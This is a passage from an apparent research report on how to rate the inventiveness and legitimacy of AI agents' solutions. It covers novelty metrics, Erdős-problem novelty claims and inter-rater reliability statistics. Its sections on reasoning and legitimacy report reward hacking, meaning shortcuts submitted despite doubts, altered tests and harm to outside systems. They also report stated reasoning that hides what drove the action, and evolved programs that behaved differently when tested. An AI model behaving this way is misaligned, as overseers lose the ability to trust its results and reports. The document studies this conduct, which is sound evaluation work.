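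The top rating, 4, has problems too. Engineers switch between kinds of neural network all the time, so a 4 can go to an ordinary change that this agent hadn't yet tried. The first attempt in a run gets a 4 by convention, because there is nothing to compare it with. Bhushan and colleagues use it only as a baseline when they track P-creativity over a run. Changing the task also earns a 4. A rater who applied the rubric to the locked-door example would probably have to give the crate a 4, whether or not the agent was supposed to change the task.

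### Ten Kaggle competitions

Bhushan and colleagues used this rubric in the most thorough attempt so far to measure both of Boden's kinds of novelty in agents. They chose ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning system for a given dataset, including competitions to spot diseased cassava leaves in photographs and to grade school essays. Kaggle suited the study because it has an objective score for usefulness and a large public record of what people tried. For each competition, they used 877 to 3,747 public notebooks, which contain people's code and results, as the reference set for H-creativity.

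The agents were GPT-5 and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, each in a harness called AIDE. Qwen3-32B also ran in a second harness, AIRA-Dojo. In the main experiments, each combination of model and harness had eight runs per competition, and each run could last up to eight hours and ten *episodes*. An episode starts when the agent proposes a plan and ends when its code produces a valid score, so it includes any failed attempts in between.

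Three annotators, two master's students and a senior undergraduate, rated 300 episodes for P-creativity after a joint training session. Their agreement was 0.724 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. That is good for ratings of creativity, but the task was easier than most because the annotators only had to compare an agent with its own earlier attempts and could see all of them.

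The researchers then tested whether software could reproduce these ratings. A GPT-5 judge with the same rubric had a correlation of 0.732 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean it ranked the episodes in the same order. The researchers also tried measures based on *embeddings*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The best of these used the distance to the nearest earlier episode, much as InnoGym does, and reached 0.637. Bhushan and colleagues think the judge did better because it could tell a new algorithm from a new way of writing an old one.

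For H-creativity, the judge could not read thousands of notebooks for every episode, so an embedding search picked out the most similar ones and GPT-5 compared the agent's approach with those. It used another scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means a variant of an existing human solution and 4 means a fundamentally different one. An aspect of the approach counted as new only if it differed from every selected notebook, so an old approach could still look new if the search missed the closest notebook. The annotators rated only P-creativity, so the 0.732 is at best indirect evidence that the H-creativity scores are right.

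| Solutions | Average H-creativity (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as those of gold medallists, and were more novel in nine of the ten competitions. Yet only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25%) did well enough for any medal. People who won better medals tended to have more novel solutions, but for the agents, changes in P-creativity from one episode to the next had almost no correlation with changes in performance (−0.02 for GPT-5). Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the agents can find unexplored approaches but can't turn them into better results.

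The human medallists' low scores may reflect their incentives more than how inventive they could have been. Their notebooks date from after each competition closed, when they could read everything other competitors had shared and had good reason to reuse what worked. The researchers compared each of these notebooks only with earlier ones. This gave the medallists a smaller reference set than the agents had, which should, if anything, have raised the medallists' scores.

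The reference set also covers only what Kaggle users tried on the same task. Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that no one could measure novelty against the whole of machine learning. But a standard technique from a neighbouring field would look new if it were missing from the notebooks. Experienced competitors might have left it out because they expected it to do badly, and the agent's lack of expertise would then raise its novelty score. Some of the notebooks may also have been in the agents' training data, since all of them are public. The researchers consider pure memorization unlikely because the solutions were so far from the human ones, but they can't rule out leakage.

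Their results also show how much the two reference sets matter. Over a run, GPT-5's P-creativity fell while its H-creativity rose, even though in principle anything H-creative is also P-creative. This can happen when an agent repeats its own earlier work and that work is still very different from everyone else's. In one run on the cassava leaves, the agent found an approach by its fourth episode that the judge rated 4 for H-creativity. It spent the rest of the run refining that approach, and its P-creativity dropped to 0.

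### When the wrong solution scores highest

Bhushan and colleagues worried that their scale might reward difference for its own sake. To test this, they scored agents' solutions to one competition as if they were solutions to another with a different kind of data. They might, for example, compare a program for grading essays with notebooks about cassava leaves. These solutions worked well on their own tasks but were useless for the task at hand. They averaged 2.39, far above the 1.42 that GPT-5 got on the right task.

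The researchers treat 2.39 as a ceiling, the novelty score to expect from work that has nothing to do with the task. If the agents had been exploring aimlessly, they should have scored close to it. They scored well below it, so the researchers conclude that the agents' novelty reflects "genuine algorithmic positioning rather than undirected divergence".

The test rules out the worst case, in which the agents ignored the task altogether, but it is less good at ruling out a milder case, in which only some of their work was irrelevant. If 60% of an agent's episodes were as novel as a gold medallist's (0.74) and the other 40% were as irrelevant as the wrong-task solutions (2.39), the average would be 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 2.39, or 1.40, which is very close to GPT-5's 1.42. The agents probably didn't do this, since every episode had to produce a valid submission for the right competition. But an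 average of 1.42 could come from relevant inventions, partly irrelevant work or a mixture, and comparing it with the ceiling doesn't show which.

A novelty scale that ranks the wrong answer above every right one would also reward agents for drifting away from the problem if it were used to choose between them or train them. The researchers answer that novelty is only half of creativity and that they measure usefulness separately. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't help a rater whose rubric adds novelty to the other scores, because a high novelty rating for an irrelevant approach still raises the total. InnoGym multiplies novelty by feasibility to prevent this, but the cell-image task shows that a solution can be feasible and still fail almost completely.

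### When earlier work turns up

Mathematics is a good place to test claims of H-creativity, because people keep checking them. Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists many of them as open or solved. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, but the model had found papers that already contained the solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

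Weil had in effect assumed that if one person hadn't read a solution, none existed. The following month Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), described the same kind of work more accurately as locating published solutions. The solutions weren't new, but finding them was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

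People who knew about this episode still made a similar mistake. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning 2025, an undergraduate named Kevin Barreto announced what he and a friend believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a paper published in 1977.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such claims shrink. In December 2025 the team ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 700 problems the site then listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions they could grade as definitely right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. At one point the team thought nine solutions were new, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature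 and consulted outside experts. Quanta Magazine later put it at four, which suggests that it fell again.

None of the drop from nine to five came from errors in the proofs. Feng and colleagues say searching for earlier solutions was harder for their experts than checking the mathematics. They call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and InnoGym's formula implies the same for any incomplete reference set. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had found all the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed too minor.

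One of the 13, Erdős problem 397, shows how an answer's novelty depends on what it is compared with. The agent's log showed no sign that it had copied a solution, so the answer was new by the standard of that run. People later found that the problem closely matched one from a 2012 test for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team, so the answer wasn't new historically. Feng and colleagues call the Erdős problem a variant of the olympiad one, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats them as the same problem. Whether the answer was new relative to the training data is unknown. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from training without knowing or saying where it came from.

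Later projects have included the literature search in their results. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* lists 126 full solutions, 140 attempts where the literature already had the answer, and 116 where it implied one. Its claims of novelty remain provisional until specialists have looked further, because the search may have missed an earlier paper, and a single one is enough to show that a solution isn't new.

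## When an unexpected solution deserves credit

An approach can be new by any standard and still deserve little credit because it failed, succeeded by accident or broke the rules. A single rating for inventiveness combines four questions: did the approach work, did it help with the problem, did the agent devise it, and was it legitimate? If a rater gives the crate in run C a 2 out of 4, nobody else can tell whether it was a brilliant trick that broke the rules or a dull one that followed them.

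### Good ideas that fail

Psychologists usually treat whether an idea works and how much it helps as one requirement, usefulness. Chan and Schunn (2023), in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, argue for rating them separately. *Feasibility* is how easily someone could carry out an idea, and *impact* is how much the idea would help solve the problem if it worked. Their example is the flying machines proposed before the Wright brothers, which had great potential impact but didn't fly.

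One study used 318 proposals from OpenIDEO, a website where the public suggests solutions to social problems, to test whether experts could judge a proposal's impact separately from its feasibility. Six or seven experts on each problem rated the proposals from 1 to 6 for novelty, impact and feasibility. The question about impact began "Assuming it works". Among the ideas for making voting more accessible, a long-term project to design an ideal polling place averaged 4.3 for impact and 2.2 for feasibility, while having children accompany their parents to the polls averaged 2.3 and 4.0. Across all the proposals, the correlation between impact and feasibility was only 0.29, so neither is a good substitute for the other. The experts were more consistent about feasibility (a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect) and impact (0.65) than about novelty (0.57).

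These experts were rating proposals that nobody had yet carried out. A rater of an agent's run also knows how it ended, but a failure should affect the rating only if it shows something about the method. Suppose the agent in run B works out the light and searches digit by digit, but the game crashes after entry 29, one entry before the door would have opened. The method has the same impact as before and practically the same feasibility, because it had nothing to do with the crash. Suppose another agent tries to stack the crates and climb out through a skylight, but the crates are slippery and the stack always collapses. That idea would have had just as much impact, but its failure shows that it wasn't feasible in this room.

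A rater can tell the cases apart by removing the obstacle and letting the run continue. Restoring the crashed game doesn't change the agent's problem, but making the crates less slippery makes it easier. It is harder to rate an agent that understands the light but misreads one count, so that its search goes wrong. Its idea was good but its execution was poor, and the rater needs to know whether execution counts. Bhushan and colleagues' agents, whose novel approaches rarely performed well, may have had either problem.

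Raters need to score both impact and feasibility. If they scored only impact, they would have to give a high rating to a perpetual motion machine, which Chan and Schunn mention as an idea that would be impactful in theory but that nobody could ever build. InnoGym's cell-image program ran but was almost useless, so it would rate highly if only feasibility counted.

### Luck, insight and wrong ideas that work

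The agent in run D had no method, but a rater has to infer that from the record, and a quick success has other explanations, such as the agent finding the code written down. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 1% chance that the code was in a file the agent could read, and that if so, the agent would certainly have got in. Three blind guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. Given that the door opened, the agent is about 34 times as likely to have read the code as to have guessed it (0.01 divided by 0.99 × 0.0003).

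*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a direct check for leaks. It adapts a set of text games, including the code-breaking game Mastermind, by hiding the answer in a file, and its software flags every run in which the agent opens that file.

The actions in run B are much better evidence of a method. The agent stopped changing each digit as soon as it was right. An agent that ignored the light and chose each stopping point at random would do this once in 10,000 runs, so the light almost certainly guided the search.

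An agent can use the light without fully understanding it, though. Suppose the keypad keeps the last code on display, and the agent believes that each correct digit permanently unlocks part of the door. It would have no reason to change a correct digit, so it could type the same codes as an agent that understood the light. Beger and colleagues likewise found that models reached right answers with wrong rules in grid puzzles. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether a wrong theory that leads to a good method is an insight. It deserves less credit if the aim is to predict what the agent will do at the next door, because the theory may mislead it there.

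### How far to trust the agent's explanation

A rater can look at what the agent did, any notes it kept, and its stated reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. Actions are the firmest evidence, but they still need interpreting. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models labelled 523 passages from agents' runs using the same codebook, and all three chose the same detailed label for only 330 (63%). *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that its automated raters consistently agreed less with people about an agent's process than about its outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective.

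An agent's stated reasoning may not settle whether an unexpected solution deserves credit, because some developers hide it and it may not describe what produced the action. Researchers often test for the second problem by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

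An agent's explanation can be correct and complete without describing the reasoning it used. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that contains enough information to reach the answer from reasoning that the model relied on. The agent in run B might write a perfect account of the light while typing codes from a memorised routine. Anyone could open the door by following that account, but it would be a rationalisation of what the agent did in this run.

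Stated reasoning is still worth considering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that models can keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. Notes the agent wrote while still experimenting with the light therefore deserve more trust than an explanation it wrote after the door opened. It is hard to say how much more, because faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning (*Lie to Me*, 2026).

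Agents can also do the same thing and describe it very differently. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score without producing a better model. It ran every task with and without a warning against such shortcuts. In 238 comparable pairs of runs, the agent hacked both times. Within these pairs, the agent openly questioned whether its method was valid in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it, but still submitted the hack.

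The choice of model can matter even more. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) classifies the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. In one setting, two Qwen models acknowledged the hack about 70% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B almost never did. A rater who relied on the reasoning would probably greatly underestimate how often the Llama and Gemma models hacked.

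### Running the agent again

*Position* (2026) describes testing a model's explanation by changing whatever the model called decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. An evaluator can test an approach the same way, by running the agent again in a room with one thing changed. Here is what should happen if the agent sticks to its approach each time.

| Change to the room | Run B: follows the light | Run C: uses a crate | Run D: makes three guesses |
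|---|---|---|---|
| New code | Gets in as before | Gets past | Almost certainly fails |
| No light | Method stops working | Gets past | Same chance as before |
| No crates | Gets in as before | Method stops working | Same chance as before |

Changing the code is enough to reveal the lucky guess. The agent that thinks correct digits stay unlocked can be caught only with a more specific change, such as a keypad that clears after every entry. That agent would not retype the digits it had already found, so the count on the light would drop.

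The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent keeps its notes from the first door. A rerun with the notes tests whether the agent understood the idea, while a fresh run tests whether it will find the idea again. If an agent finds the digit-by-digit search in 30% of its runs, five fresh runs will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and a rater might wrongly conclude that the original run was a fluke. An agent can understand an idea that it rarely finds, so fresh runs are better evidence about the agent in general than about the original run.

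Fresh runs can still be a useful check. In September 2026, Anthropic used them to examine a run in which one of its models had stopped a harmful action unprompted. When the researchers restarted the model from earlier points in that run, it usually continued the action, so they concluded that its decision to stop may have been luck.

Evaluators were changing environments to expose tricks long before language-model agents existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which improve a design by repeatedly copying it, changing it at random and keeping the best versions. In one experiment, simple neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored most of their visual input and did the opposite of whatever had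 last worked. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

If an agent can tell a rerun from the real task, the rerun may show only how the agent behaves when tested. In another anecdote, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they saw them.

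Prasad and colleagues built a changed environment into their tasks. In one task, the number to predict depended partly on measurements and partly on an arbitrary amount for each user or device. The same users appeared in the training data and the visible test, so an agent could look up the arbitrary part without learning anything general. A hidden test with new users made that impossible. On the tasks that measured prediction error, the median increase in error on the hidden test was 1.005 for runs that the judge models labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. (The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this isn't independent confirmation of their labels.)

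Reruns can't show whether using the crate was legitimate, because a trick that breaks the rules can work as reliably as one that follows them.

### Was the crate cheating?

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes many similar cases. A program meant to repair faulty sorting software made it return an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output wasn't out of order. Virtual creatures bred for speed grew tall and fell over. Robots in a video game learned to wiggle up walls that players had placed for them to walk around. When physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, an algorithm put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and the team that ran it responded by asking why the physicists' model had allowed it.

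The usual way to settle such disputes is to ask what the designer intended. Without knowing an environment's purpose, we can't tell a solution from a malfunction. The empty list passed the tests, but the designer wanted a program that sorts. Following this principle, Prasad and colleagues instruct their judge models to count a solution as reward hacking if it scores well but fails to serve the intended objective, even if the agent reached it by ordinary optimisation and never meant to cheat.

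The objection is that designers have no intentions about things they never thought of. The designer of the locked door neither forbade nor permitted using the crates to get past it. Asking the designer now would produce a new decision, and another designer might decide differently.

Raters cannot rely on the designer's expectations either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes how the physicist Mario Krenn had a program design experiments that entangle several photons, or link their states. Krenn thought nine dimensions of entanglement was the absolute limit with the equipment he allowed, but the program found a design with ten. It had broken no rules, and Krenn and his colleagues wrote a paper about the technique.

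A defender of intentions can reply that a purpose covers more than a plan. The crate defeats the purpose of a room meant to test deduction, whether or not the designer foresaw it, although it is what the designer hoped for if the room is meant to test improvisation. This is a good reply when the purpose is that specific, but a purpose like "see how the agent copes with an unfamiliar room" wouldn't help raters decide whether the crate deserves credit.

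The agent may not know the purpose either. For example, Roth and colleagues' instructions for the word game Wordle don't prohibit reading other files, so the agent has to work out whether it may. The researchers treat repeated hacking, and reasoning that shows the agent planning it, as signs that the hack was deliberate, but they admit that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a few programming problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers, and agents hacked much more often on these problems. Some of them were essentially impossible to pass without writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. It seems harsh to call that cheating in the same sense as the empty list. Still, missing instructions don't excuse everything, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had harmed real outside systems while pursuing test tasks.

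Raters can agree very well about legitimacy when someone has spelled out the purpose and the likely exploits. Prasad and colleagues had two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, label 1,258 runs as reward hacking or not. The judges agreed on 93.6% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. (Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

Agreement was weaker on a task where the data were random and there was nothing to learn. The judges agreed on 86.4% of those runs, but both found hacking fairly rare there, so independent verdicts at the same rates would have matched about 72% of the time. Kappa was only 0.52, mainly because the judges differed on how large a gain had to be to count as more than noise. People labelled a small set of runs, mostly hard cases, and each judge agreed with the human label on 19 of the 25 runs that had a clear one.

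The 93.6% is probably close to a best case, because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and told the judges what they were. They still had to decide what counted as hacking. The agents' instructions prohibited using the test answers except through the scoring program. On the random-data task, agents often read the answers anyway, but the judges were to count this as hacking only if it carried over into the submitted solution. A run could therefore break a rule without counting as a hack, whereas the crate solution broke no rule but may have defeated the purpose.

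An approach that defeats the purpose could still get a high rating for inventiveness. The main argument against this is that developers who use the ratings to train agents will teach them to look for loopholes. ARC-AGI-3's cap, which treats all shortcuts alike, is a compromise. But a zero for the crate would hide that the agent noticed something the designer had missed. Separate ratings for inventiveness and legitimacy would preserve that information, and developers could still refuse to reward the approach.

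Dharna and colleagues describe physicists who made this distinction without a rubric. An AI controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the researchers never to use it again.

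## What it means for a rating to be objective

Even if evaluators rate inventiveness and legitimacy separately, a person or a model still has to choose each rating, and anyone who relies on the ratings will want to know whether they are objective. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004) distinguishes eight senses of the word. Someone who calls a result objective in any of these senses is urging others to trust it. Four meanings matter most when someone rates an agent's run.

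- *Fixed procedure*: everyone follows the same rules to reach the rating.
- *Agreement*: raters who work separately give the same rating.
- *Freedom from bias*: nobody's wishes or interests take the place of evidence.
- *Correctness*: the rating is true of the run.

Douglas's example of a fixed procedure is a multiple-choice test. Once someone has made the key, anyone who marks the test will get the same score. Raters can also agree without shared rules, and Douglas finds that kind of agreement more convincing, because people using their own judgment have more ways to disagree.

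Douglas describes freedom from bias as compatible with having values. A rater may think overlooking an invention is worse than praising a simple trick, and so look harder for inventions. But the rater can't ignore part of the record because it would spoil a good score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes correctness as faithfulness to facts. On that view, a careful rater who gets the facts wrong hasn't been objective.

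### Having one kind without the others

An evaluator could measure inventiveness by counting the words in an agent's notes. The procedure is fixed, and any two people will get the same count whatever they think of the agent, but the count has almost nothing to do with inventiveness. An agent that tried every code on a locked door and took long notes would score higher than one that used a crate to get past the door and wrote nothing.

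A shared procedure doesn't guarantee agreement either, if following it takes judgment. The two raters who gave the crate a 4 and a 1 on Grand Valley's rubric followed the same instructions. Douglas reserves "procedural objectivity" for processes that give the same outcome whoever carries them out, and most rubrics don't meet that standard. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that even the same judge model's scores varied across repeated runs, and were almost arbitrary in the worst case.

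Raters can also agree and be wrong. Three people who have never played a video game, working separately and with no stake in the answer, might each conclude that nobody has ever used a crate to get past a door. Douglas warns that agreement can come from a group illusion, or from shared values that lead every observer to disregard the same thing.

An unbiased rater working alone can be wrong. Someone with no interest in the result might skim past the six entries in which agent B tested the light and mistake the rest of the search for luck. Conversely, an employee of the company that built the agent might correctly say, before reading the record, that the crate trick was new to the game's designer. But the employee followed no procedure, was biased, and may not persuade anyone else.

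### The appeal of a fixed procedure

People readily trust fixed procedures partly for historical reasons, even though such procedures guarantee so little. According to a review in American Scientist, the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace objectivity as a dominant scientific ideal to the mid-19th century, when new mechanical ways of making images, especially photography, were spreading. They studied scientific atlases, collections of reference images that scientists used to identify plants, classify clouds or map the body.

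Early photography was attractive because the camera seemed to take human choices out of the picture, even though many paintings looked more like their subjects because they were in colour. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, write that "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity". Their later book *Objectivity* (2007) contrasts this ideal with two rivals, trained judgment and truth-to-nature, the latter of which had the atlas maker idealise a specimen to capture its essentials. An agent's action count is a lot like an early photograph, because nobody's taste affects it but it leaves out much of what a rater of inventiveness wants to see.

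A fixed procedure doesn't remove value judgments, because someone has to choose the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic rather than politically negotiated. But the index is based on the assumption that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer, which is a controversial ethical claim. An evaluator who decides in advance that novelty counts double has also built a value judgment into the rules.

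There is a practical reason to accept these drawbacks. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, argues that officials turn to numbers when they lack the standing to defend their experts' judgment. A company that rates its own agents may well be in that position, since outsiders have good reason to distrust its opinion but can at least check its counts.

### Reliability and validity

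Researchers who design tests and questionnaires distinguish *reliability* from *validity*. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same run agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, rating a run by its word count is perfectly reliable but has practically no validity.

Low reliability limits how well a rating can measure quality. If a judge model gives the same run a 1 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon, at least one of those ratings is wrong. In the standard model, where random error is the only source of unreliability, the correlation between a rating and the quality it should measure can't exceed the square root of the reliability. A rater with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.63.

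Reliability is much easier to check than validity, because checking it requires only more ratings. To check validity directly, an evaluator needs another way to find the right answer. Early thermometer makers had this problem. To convert the length of a column of fluid to a temperature, they had to know how the fluid expands, but they couldn't test any assumption about the expansion without a thermometer already known to be correct.

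The Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains that thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between the fixed points of 0°C and 100°C. Researchers eventually favoured air thermometers because they agreed best with one another, which made them the most reliable but not necessarily the most accurate. Raters of inventiveness are worse off because they have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water to start from.

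### When 86% agreement means very little

When inventions are rare, a high rate of agreement can make ratings look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters label 100 runs as novel or not novel. Each calls 10 runs novel, and their labels match on 86.

| | Rater 2: novel | Rater 2: not novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: novel | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Rater 1: not novel | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

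Nearly all of the 86% agreement comes from the 83 runs that neither rater labeled novel. If each rater had picked 10 runs at random to label novel, both would have said "novel" on 1% of runs (0.1 × 0.1) and "not novel" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Their labels would have matched on 82% of runs, close to the observed 86%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the raters did, as a share of the most they could have improved on it:

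kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The low figure seems fair, because each rater called ten runs novel and only three of those runs were the same. A third rater who labelled every run "not novel" without opening a record would agree with rater 1 on 90% of runs, more than the conscientious rater 2 does, but would have a kappa of 0.

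The same raw agreement would be respectable if novel runs were common. If each rater had called 50 runs novel, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreeing on 86 runs would give a kappa of 0.72.

But kappa depends on how common novel runs are, as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two raters each spot 80% of the truly novel runs and wrongly flag 5% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. If half the runs are novel, the raters will agree on about 79% of them, with a kappa of 0.58. If only one run in 20 is novel, the same raters will agree on 89%, but their kappa will fall to 0.33. An evaluator therefore can't compare a kappa from a batch of ordinary runs with one from a batch full of inventions. Publishing the whole table, as above, lets readers see where the raters disagree.

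In its basic form, kappa also applies only to two raters who have both labelled every run, and it treats all disagreements as equally bad. Most rubrics have ordered levels, and a project may have several raters who have each seen only some of the runs. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both. It takes the average disagreement between ratings of the same run, divides it by the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set, and subtracts the result from 1. If ratings of the same run differed a quarter as much as random pairs, alpha would be 0.75, close to the 0.724 that Bhushan and colleagues' annotators achieved.

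Krippendorff's alpha lets the evaluator choose how much each kind of disagreement counts, so a 4 against a 3 can count for far less than a 4 against a 0. Alpha also falls if one rater is always a point harsher than another. A correlation would not fall in that case, because both raters still put the runs in the same order.

### What more raters can fix

One obvious remedy for unreliable ratings is to average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

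R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the combined ratings of six raters have a reliability of (6 × 0.40) / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. Doubling the panel to 12 raises it only to 0.89.

The formula works because each rating can be split into a part that all the raters share and an error particular to one rater. A reliability of 0.40 means that the shared part accounts for 40% of the variation in one rater's scores and individual error for the other 60%. Averaging six raters' scores keeps the shared variation at 40 but divides the error variation by six, from 60 to 10. The shared part is then 40 out of 50, so the average has a reliability of 0.80. This assumes that the raters are about equally reliable and that their errors are independent, so raters who discuss a run before scoring it will seem more reliable than they are.

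The weak point is that the shared part may include a shared mistake. Suppose only half of it reflects how inventive the runs were, and the other half reflects a tendency among all the raters to be impressed by long, confident explanations. If that tendency is unrelated to real inventiveness, averaging has these effects.

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with real inventiveness |
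|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The panel of 100 is almost perfectly reliable, but no number of raters could raise the correlation above 0.71. Averaging removes the raters' random errors but keeps the errors they share, which no one could detect from the scores.

A varied panel is the natural defence against what Douglas points out is an easy mistake for like-minded people, sharing a bias without noticing. Six programmers, for example, may all be unaware of an old video-game trick that one keen player would recognise. But she also notes that raters need some common standards and competence to judge at all, and that the more uniform these requirements are, the less varied the panel will be. Asking one judge model to score a run six times gives about the least varied panel possible, so it will even out the model's inconsistency but not its consistent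 biases.

### When more than one rating is right

This report has so far treated disagreement between raters as error, which assumes that each run has one correct rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many items don't have one. They use *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. Even a single rater may consider more than one rating correct, so indeterminacy is not just a difference of opinion between raters.

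A related workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, separates two causes of indeterminacy. Instructions can be *ambiguous*, meaning they leave out context, or *vague*, meaning they rely on a poorly defined concept. The question "Did the agent solve the problem inventively?" is both, because it doesn't specify whether the problem was the door or the code, and it doesn't define "inventively."

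Most rating tasks make people pick one answer anyway, which hides the indeterminacy. Suppose 100 raters have to answer yes or no to whether the crate solved the problem, and 55 choose yes. Those 55 may think yes is the only defensible answer, while the other 45 think the same of no. Or 10 may be sure of yes while the other 90 consider both answers reasonable, and half of those 90 happen to pick yes. The raters disagree far more in the first case than in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion would produce the same answers.

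Guerdan and colleagues then tested whether this matters when evaluators choose a judge model. Evaluators usually pick the model whose forced answers best match people's. The study used 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as the toxicity of comments and the fluency of summaries. Each model answered once by choosing a single rating and once by selecting every rating that could reasonably apply, which the researchers call a *response set*. They sampled each model ten times per item.

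The models handled doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency task, the estimated chance that a model that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Two judges can therefore see the same uncertainty in an item and still give different forced answers.

On the toxicity task, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. The researchers then scored each model on *decision consistency*, the share of comments it would allow or suppress just as people would, taking response sets into account. Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet did 30% worse. The published version of the paper covers nine models and puts the largest shortfall at 31%, while an early draft reported 34.5% for the same pair. These percentages show how much worse a judge evaluators could end up with, in the worst case, by choosing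 it the usual way. They don't mean that a third of the ratings were wrong.

The results also depend on how often people would have accepted a second rating. The human data contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to assume this rate, and they tried a range of values taken from the models. In the early draft, Sonnet was a much better judge than Mistral Small if people would have accepted only the rating they gave. Mistral Small did better only if at least 30% of people who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers consider this plausible because the two models that best matched people behaved that way. The study is decent evidence that forced answers can badly mislead an evaluator, but weaker evidence of how often they do. None of the tasks involved inventiveness, although "inventive" seems at least as vague as "toxic".

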